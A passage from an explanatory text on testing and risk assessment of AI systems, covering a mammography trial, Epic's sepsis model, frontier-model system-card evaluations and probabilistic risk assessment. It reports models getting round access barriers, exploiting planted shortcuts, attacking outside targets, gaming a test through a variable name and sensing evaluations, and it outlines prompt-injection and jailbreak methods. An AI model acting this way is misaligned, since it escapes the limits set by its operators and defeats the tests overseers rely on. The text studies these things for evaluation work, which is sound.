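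Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

To calculate these detection rates, the researchers needed to know which cancers screening had missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, as reported in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is about 82 women against 93. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers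 with AI and 262 without it:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have made the woman ill. Finding a harmless cancer raises the detection rate without helping the patient. The interval cancer rate is better evidence of benefit, and the difference in that rate was small enough to be due to chance. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard practice by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance, and it took far less of radiologists' work.

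This evidence took years to collect. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait for interval cancers to appear. They tested one AI system in one country, so a clinic with a newer version or different scanners still needs evidence that the result applies there.

### A failure in use: predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

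In one external validation, Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

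*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several causes. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with records that didn't match clinical definitions of sepsis. A model can score well on such a test by predicting what doctors and billing staff will enter in the records, which is of little use as an early warning.

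Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

Most alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 visits analyzed involved sepsis, so the model would flag about 25 of those 41, along with 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, would be correct. At the other sites, between 20% and 26% would be correct.

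The 60% also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.699).

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. Even validating the scores well locally would not show whether the alerts save lives, because that depends on how quickly staff respond and whether they had already noticed the infection.

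### What made the tests informative

The breast-screening trial was informative largely because the researchers could establish the right answer independently of the AI system. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent whatever score the software gave the scan. In the sepsis case, both the inputs and the labels came from records shaped by doctors' suspicions, which made the first model look better than it was. Engineers can judge collision avoidance against stated rules, without waiting for accidents.

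Engineering testing also carries over more easily when the task is narrow. Five numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, and screening scans follow a standard procedure, so testers can cover or sample the operating conditions without having to imagine everything that might happen. The meaning of hospital records changes with local habits, even though the records look equally orderly, so a large test in one hospital was weak evidence of how a system would perform in another. Road traffic is much more varied, so vehicle standards require a search for unknown scenarios and continued monitoring after release.

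The Swedish trial also compared radiologists working with the system to existing practice, so a clinic deciding whether to adopt the system could use the result directly. A test of the software alone would not have shown how radiologists respond to its marks. Researchers could run the trial without understanding what the network had learned, but they needed a stable version of the system and enough time to observe the outcome. Both are harder to secure when developers release updates every few months.

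## Do the tests given to general-purpose models count as verification and validation?

Some of these tests come close to verification, but very few amount to validation. The maker of a scan reader knows what the product is for and can test it for that use, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its product is for, so it mostly measures general ability and looks for particular dangers. Developers publish the results in a document called a system card, which accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes all the common kinds of test and compares most results with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

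### What developers test before release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In HealthBench Professional, the model answers questions of the kind clinicians ask, and a grader marks each answer against a rubric, a list of points that earn or lose credit. Long answers tend to cover more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 with answers that averaged 3,185 characters:

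68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 = 64.7

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. The comparison supports the claim that Astra writes better answers to such questions, but it doesn't show that 64.7 is good enough for a hospital.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. Of the four tests that cover laboratory skill, three have thresholds near the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, and its threshold is based on the experts' most common answers.

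| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI therefore treated it as having "High" capability in biology, a level at which company policy requires added safeguards. The scores support this precaution, but they don't establish that a novice with Astra could make a weapon.

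In red teaming, people or programs often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The usual score is the share of attacks that fail. On a fixed set of prompts asking for the most dangerous biological help, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The gap overstates the difference in ordinary use, because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs designed to beat earlier models. Half came from a program that wasn't used in Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise that program's prompts.

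A persistent attacker can defeat a model that resists nearly every attempt. One common attack hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attempts in OpenAI's own test. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰). Gray Swan, an outside company, used a harder collection of attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A red-team score therefore applies to particular attackers making a particular number of attempts.

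Tests of safeguards examine the model together with its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and replies. Testers have to count both the harmful requests that get through and the harmless ones that are refused, since a system that refused everything would never give dangerous help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 66.2% of the requests it should refuse but allowed 99% of the harmless ones.

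Behavioural tests give the model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. In one, the model is working in office software and meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. OpenAI wants the model to respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. This supports the claim that Sol is more likely than Astra to look for a way round barriers in those scenarios when the product's other safeguards are switched off.

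### How the tests compare with the engineering standard

An engineer would first look for a requirement. The safeguard and behavioural tests have at least a rough one, because OpenAI's policies define which requests the model must refuse. A tester can check whether the model refuses them, which is effectively verification, though it isn't called that. HealthBench has no such requirement, because nobody has specified what a general-purpose model must achieve on medical questions.

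Operating conditions are harder to specify. OpenAI describes the test conditions, such as which tools the model had and how long it could reason, but customers can use the model for almost anything. Many of the test cases are also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent normal traffic, so a tester can't use them to estimate failures per million conversations. OpenAI came closer to representative testing when it gave Astra 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, though employees may not resemble customers.

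Results also go out of date quickly. In September, OpenAI judged Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra's successor reached that level in November.

There is some argument that the tests cover the dangers OpenAI has in mind. The tacit-knowledge questions, for example, span all five stages of making a biological weapon. There is no comparable argument for the model's behaviour as a whole, and two tests of the same tendency can give very different impressions. In one test, OpenAI set Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted an unauthorised shortcut in the surrounding software. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs.

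The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result might have thought that Astra always stayed within its assigned task.

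Finally, an engineer would look for a pass mark fixed in advance. The biology thresholds in the table come from experts' scores, so they are fairly resistant to wishful thinking. However, OpenAI calls them "indicative", so crossing one informs a judgement without settling it. OpenAI also has newer tests for the "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a novel threat. It consulted 14 outside experts about the thresholds for these tests and describes the thresholds as preliminary. Most of the other results carry the note "higher is better" and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be safe enough.

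OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that determine a capability level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least tell which scores count. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one of the new exploratory tests, in which the model predicts whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. The test draws on only 21 experimental results.

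### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or quality it is supposed to measure. The tacit-knowledge test shows how easily a test can fall short of this. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, or 63%. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals and incomplete answers as correct, which came to 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Only the first score is below the 80% threshold. It counts refusals as wrong, so it partly measures willingness to answer as well as knowledge.

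Even the 90% score is for choosing among written answers. The feared harm depends on whether a novice using the model could carry out the work in a laboratory, and someone can know which step went wrong without having the skill to perform it correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

A model may also find a shortcut. In a test of protein design, Astra received five candidate proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. Only one in each set did, but the instructions didn't include this information. Some interim versions of Astra inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI has retired the test.

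Memory can have a similar effect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version.

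The scoring rule itself may reward detail that users don't need. On the general version of HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, gives answers about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its length-adjusted score was 53.2, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its medical advice may have become less complete, or it may only have left out unnecessary detail. OpenAI notes that the answers were shorter than those it had used to calibrate the adjustment.

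Outside testers sometimes can't be sure which model they are measuring. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened every prompt sent to its model Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. A benchmark run through those apps may describe the product fairly well, because customers get the same substitution. But it would underestimate what Fable 5 itself can do, and a risk assessor needs to know that in case someone gets past the screening.

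### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools, more time or extra training. It matters most when a low score is reassuring, as in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a careless test then makes the model look safer. In ordinary engineering, a supplier has to show that the product works, so a careless test is likely to count against the supplier.

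In one assessment, OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used web browser in a laboratory, with up to 64 subagents working at once. Human experts supervised but could not give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat those as well. If the experts had stopped the test after a day, they would have recorded that Astra failed to produce an attack.

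Tests can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. More testing reduces this error. By the 3/n rule, 300 failures in a row would put the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But that bound holds only for the same prompts, tools and time limit, and somebody may find a better prompt after release. For this reason, OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound.

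Testers can still make a low score more convincing by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. In a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, both well below the threshold of 0.60, so refusals probably didn't lower Astra's score much. But further training on protein data might raise the score, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability.

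### The dispute over what these tests have replaced

Khlaaf and West argue that capability tests and company-set thresholds have displaced established test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), especially in defence. They cite Task Force Lima, a US Department of Defense group set up to determine how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use, which chose capability evaluation over traditional safety practice. They would replace red teaming with boundary or stress testing, in which engineers push a system to the edges of its specified conditions. A general-purpose model has no specified conditions, so a red team has no standard for judging whether it has searched enough.

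Khlaaf and West also object to the vocabulary borrowed from engineering, because it may persuade a buyer that a model complies with safety standards. They point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, whereas engineers use one to argue that a system meets an existing target.

Their complaint about independence partly applies to Astra. OpenAI chose most of the tests, set the thresholds, and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It based that last decision partly on an internal report that it has published only in summary. Outside groups also examined the model, but often briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

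Brief outside testing can still find serious faults. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biology classifiers off, earlier models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November. The full product had blocked these requests throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of protection. SecureBio chose its own methods but depended on OpenAI for access.

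The main reply to Khlaaf and West is that a model without an intended use has no specification to verify, so testing has to start from the harms people fear. For example, the maker of the symptom chatbot could test every requirement without asking about dangerous viruses, because no patient needs the app to discuss them. But the underlying model may be able to help someone grow such a virus, and every other company that rents the model could miss this for the same reason, so somebody has to test the model itself. Khlaaf and West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when people apply systematic safety thinking to them.

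That reply justifies using capability tests to investigate hazards, but not to show that a model is fit for a hospital or a weapons system, which is the use Khlaaf and West most object to. NIST's draft outline adds that formal verification of large models is generally unachievable. A system can still be tested for a particular application, as in the Swedish screening trial.

Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a measure of safety, because AI systems fail in different ways from people. This is a good objection to the claim that a chatbot is safe because it makes as few mistakes as a doctor. It is weaker against OpenAI's biology thresholds, which compare the model with experts to estimate how much expertise it could offer a novice.

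### A science of evaluation

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, take a middle position. They agree that fixed benchmarks are poor guides to performance in real use and that red teaming as currently practised doesn't allow systematic assessment. But they think it is hard to define exactly what to measure in open-ended systems. They propose that evaluators study behaviour in realistic settings, form hypotheses that a test could disprove, and revise their measurements based on what happens after release.

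Misinformation is one of the examples Weidinger and colleagues use. Evaluators can check whether a model's statements are true by reading its output. They need experiments with users to learn whether people believe the false statements, and they have to study the platforms that carry those statements to learn how far they spread. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

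Monitoring after release can improve the next round of tests. If users often misunderstand a model's working code, developers can add a test of readability. In medicine, health authorities learned from incident reports that some young males developed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, so they issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage. The chatbot's maker could likewise compare its written cases with hospital records and add cases that resemble the emergencies the app missed, which would bring its tests closer to validation with each release.

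Weidinger and colleagues also want public institutions and shared tools to support this work, as the FDA does for medicines, partly because of the cost. In 2022, running the HELM collection of benchmarks once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies waived their charges.

The proposal suits harms that are common enough to observe and mild enough to tolerate while evaluators learn from them. Evaluators cannot calibrate a test for biological weapons against a record of attacks, and waiting for attacks would defeat the purpose of testing. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as controlled studies of whether novices do better at laboratory work with the model's help.

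## How does a formal risk assessment work?

A formal risk assessment breaks a possible accident into a chain of events and estimates how likely each event is. Even if the accident has never happened, assessors can often find evidence about its separate steps. Engineers developed the best-known version, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and some researchers are now adapting it to AI.

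### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

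Many people instead multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. Kaplan and Garrick object that a single total can make frequent small harms look the same as a rare disaster. The symptom chatbot would have an expected harm of 40 people a year if it seriously harmed 40 people every year, or if it normally harmed nobody but had a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that seriously harmed 4,000. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much. Assessors who are unsure of the probabilities can draw several curves to show how wrong their best estimate might be.

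Like Littlewood and Strigini, Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, and they use "frequency" only for how often something happens in repeated trials. Assessors can therefore give a probability to an event that has never happened, but the number depends on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

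### Finding the hazards

The first question is the hardest to answer systematically. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several standard techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), assessors go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For example, the chatbot's filter could let a dose through, or it could delete the instruction to call an ambulance.

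In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the system is meant to do. The chatbot is meant to give advice with the right level of urgency. For "no", the team might consider the app crashing halfway through a consultation; for "less", false reassurance; and for "more", sending people with mild headaches to hospital. Other techniques trace a harm back to its causes or, like STPA, look for unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly.

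HAZOP depends on knowing the design intent. "Less flow" has a clear meaning for a pipe in a chemical plant, and "less urgent" is clear enough for the chatbot, but a general-purpose model has no specification to deviate from. Assessors can also search databases of past AI incidents. Ziosi and colleagues caution that these databases contain the incidents that attracted attention, which may not be the most frequent or the most severe.

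### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Suppose the company has added the fixed emergency-number rule. The chatbot then misses an emergency only if the language model misses it and the rule stays silent, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the model misses 10% of emergencies, the rule stays silent in 50%, and the two failures are independent, the chatbot misses

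0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented.

An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Suppose people consult the chatbot 1,000,000 times a year and 2% of consultations, or 20,000, concern an emergency. The chatbot misses 5% of these emergencies, 40% of the users affected follow its advice to stay at home, and 10% of those who stay are seriously harmed.

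| Path through the tree | Calculation | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot recognises the emergency | 20,000 × 0.95 | 19,000 |
| Chatbot misses it, user seeks care anyway | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 | 600 |
| Chatbot misses it, user stays at home, no serious harm | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.90 | 360 |
| Chatbot misses it, user stays at home, serious harm | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 40 |

The best estimate is 40 cases of serious harm a year, but errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the last three probabilities could be half or double its stated value, the result could be as low as 40/8 = 5 or as high as 40 × 8 = 320. Those extremes occur only if all three errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and half to double is the 95% range for each probability, the 95% range for the result is narrower, about 12 to 133.

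Testing the chatbot narrows the range but still leaves it wide. If the tester's 1,000 emergencies are representative, the 50 misses she found put the miss rate at roughly 4% to 6.5%. The other two probabilities are still uncertain by a factor of two, so the range would be 8 to 208. Most of the uncertainty comes from what patients do after reading the advice and how much a delay hurts them, and more written test cases would not reduce it.

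### Judging the result

The 40 cases result from the chatbot's mistakes, but they aren't necessarily additional harm. Suppose that without the app, 1,500 of the 20,000 people would have stayed at home and 10% of those, or 150, would have come to serious harm. If everyone the chatbot sends to hospital goes, the app prevents 110 cases a year. But if nearly all of the 20,000 would otherwise have phoned a nurse and only 200 would have stayed at home, 20 would have come to serious harm without the app, so it adds 20 cases a year.

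The app's advice leads 400 people to stay at home, so the app breaks even if 400 people would have stayed at home without it. This break-even point doesn't depend on the 10% figure, as long as delay is equally dangerous in both situations. A comparison with a baseline can therefore be more reliable than the two estimates that go into it.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers compare new models with different baselines, including human performance, competitors' models and their own previous model. If each release caused 10% more harm than the one before, harm would more than double in eight releases, but each comparison with the previous model would show only a 10% increase.

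Finally, assessors judge whether the risk is tolerable. Many safety engineers use a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". They treat a risk above an upper limit as intolerable and accept one below a lower limit. They have to reduce a risk between the two limits until reducing it further would take far more money or effort than the benefit justified. If the upper limit for the chatbot were 100 serious harms a year, the best estimate of 40 would fall below it but the top of the range would not, so the company would have to decide in advance which of the two to compare with the limit.

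Kaplan and Garrick doubt that a limit can determine whether a risk is acceptable. They think people should accept a risk only in return for a benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if another option offers the same benefit more safely. On this view, 40 harms a year would be too many if a cheap follow-up message could halve them, whatever the limit. But a limit still protects people who bear the risk and receive little of the benefit, a use that Kaplan and Garrick don't discuss much.

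### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the 3/n rule, this record ruled out only melt rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. It was therefore consistent with more than one meltdown a year among the 100 plants expected by 1980.

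Rasmussen's team therefore estimated the probability of each step separately. In one chain of events, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. If the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel melts. The containment building then holds back the radioactivity for a while, so the harm depends partly on how soon the building fails.

The team put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, although that comparison excluded later deaths from cancer. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It left society as a whole to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

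The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

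The NRC responded that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, as quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. A more favourable assessment, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but also found its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

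The study's description of how accidents could happen proved more useful than its overall risk estimates. It identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. They also recommended using the trees to map accident sequences even where data were too poor for trustworthy probabilities. Six months later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

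### Weaknesses of the method

A common cause can make several safeguards fail together. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that served several safety systems. The operators improvised another way to cool the reactor, which Lewis and colleagues cite as evidence that the study underestimated people's ability to adapt during an accident. Some of the study's errors therefore overstated the risk and others understated it, which is partly why Lewis and colleagues couldn't say whether its totals were too high.

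The chatbot's fault tree has the same problem, because the language model and the fixed rule both depend on the patient's words. The rule might fail to trigger in 50% of all emergencies but in 90% of those that the model misses. The chatbot would then miss 9% of emergencies instead of 5%, and the estimate of serious harm would rise from 40 to 72 cases a year. Separate tests of the model and the rule would not reveal this, because each would still fail at the rate given in the tree.

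Assessors can also leave out whole scenarios. Lewis and colleagues consider a complete tree impossible in principle and say assessors should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omissions contribute little to the risk. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a scenario called "other" to the list and estimating its probability like any other. Assessors can always base that estimate partly on the fact that no unlisted scenario has happened yet, because they would have listed any that had.

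That evidence carries some weight after 200 reactor-years, but a chatbot that nobody has used yet has no such record, so its assessors would have to rely on experience with similar products. Kaplan and Garrick also point out that the alternatives to a reactor have unlisted dangers too, so an incomplete list alone is no reason to reject reactors. That is fair, but the unlisted dangers may be larger for one option than for another. A telephone nurse service that has run for decades, for example, has probably revealed most of its serious faults.

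Finally, a precise figure can make people forget how uncertain the estimate is. Lewis and colleagues thought the study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part, put too little emphasis on uncertainty. They also found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactors were acceptable. Even an honest range helps only if readers can check where it came from, and Lewis and colleagues called the full report "inscrutable" because reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end.

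### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to address these weaknesses with a framework they call PRA for AI. Most language models have no equivalent of pumps and valves with known failure rates, so the assessors don't start from a list of parts. They work through an index of the system's "aspects", which fall into four groups:

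- capabilities, such as planning or deductive reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that allow the system to act
- impact domains, meaning the parts of people's lives, society and nature that could suffer harm

The assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harm from the system doing something badly and harm from doing it well. For example, the chatbot might miss a heart attack, or it might be so reassuring that patients stop seeing their doctors. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because biological knowledge, for example, may be much more dangerous in a system that can order materials online.

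The assessors then trace pathways forwards from an aspect to a harm, as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible, as in a fault tree. One example from Wisakanto and colleagues starts with a system's ability to take in outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, which the system stores and later retrieves to answer a routine question. The system then follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Someone could corrupt the symptom chatbot's advice in a similar way by planting a document in its library of medical guidance. The event tree above leaves this out because it covers only unintentional errors.

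For each pathway, the assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The likelihood levels are broad, and the highest runs from 1 in 10 to even odds. Broad levels suit estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and they avoid figures like 1 in 5 billion that look more exact than they are. A table then converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

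The framework's method of combining the bands is less satisfactory. The summary for each group of aspects shows the highest risk level of any scenario in it, so that averaging doesn't hide the worst one. But if ten independent scenarios each have a 4% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰), which would belong in the top likelihood band even though each scenario on its own falls below it. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice that there are many of them.

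The assessors also record their evidence and assumptions for every pathway, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For the chatbot, they would record that the 5% came from tests and the 40% was a guess. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the final result uses the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. The written record addresses the complaint that nobody could follow the Reactor Safety Study. Assessors can also use a benchmark score or a red-team result as evidence for one step of a pathway, and the record lets readers challenge it.

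The framework exists as a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how well it covers hazards and whether different teams reach similar results, so its advantages over a less structured assessment are plausible but unproven.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

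*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional PRA fits AI poorly. Traditional PRA relies on assessors being able to identify most kinds of failure beforehand. This is hard with language models because they work in open-ended settings, nobody can easily inspect their reasoning, and their errors may look like good answers. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, nevertheless consider the adapted version a defensible foundation for further work.

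Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they don't claim that their framework deals fully with unknown dangers. The index gives assessors a reason to examine something they might have skipped, such as the chatbot's document library, but they can't tell from it how much they have still missed. They may also concentrate on the examples in the index and overlook stranger possibilities.

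Working backwards from harms answers the objection better, because harms are often easier to list than failures. The chatbot could wrongly reassure a patient through many different mistakes, but the harm in each case comes from the patient staying at home. A follow-up message two hours later to check whether the symptoms have got worse could catch some mistakes that no assessor had imagined. Similarly, Rasmussen's team could argue that a reactor would release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melted, so a containment building gives some protection whatever caused the melt.

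A general-purpose model has no comparable bottleneck. It might help someone make a virus, attack a power grid or mislead a patient, and these harms have little in common except the model. Assessors can still look for a bottleneck within each kind of harm, such as the need to order DNA from a supplier. But this works only for the kinds of harm they have thought of, so the objection is much stronger against an assessment of the model than against one of the chatbot.

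Deliberate behaviour is also harder to describe with probabilities than the failure of a pump, because an attacker searches for weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system may itself discover and exploit one. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might turn up by chance once in a million conversations, but once somebody publishes it, anyone can use it every time. Assessors have to estimate how soon someone will find such a prompt, and past failure rates are of little help.

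For a general-purpose model, a low estimate of risk therefore shows mainly that the assessors found nothing worse. A high estimate is more informative, since any scenarios they missed could only add to the risk. Assessors who find one credible path to a catastrophe can justify a safeguard against it without knowing how many others exist.

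## How are test results turned into estimates of harm?

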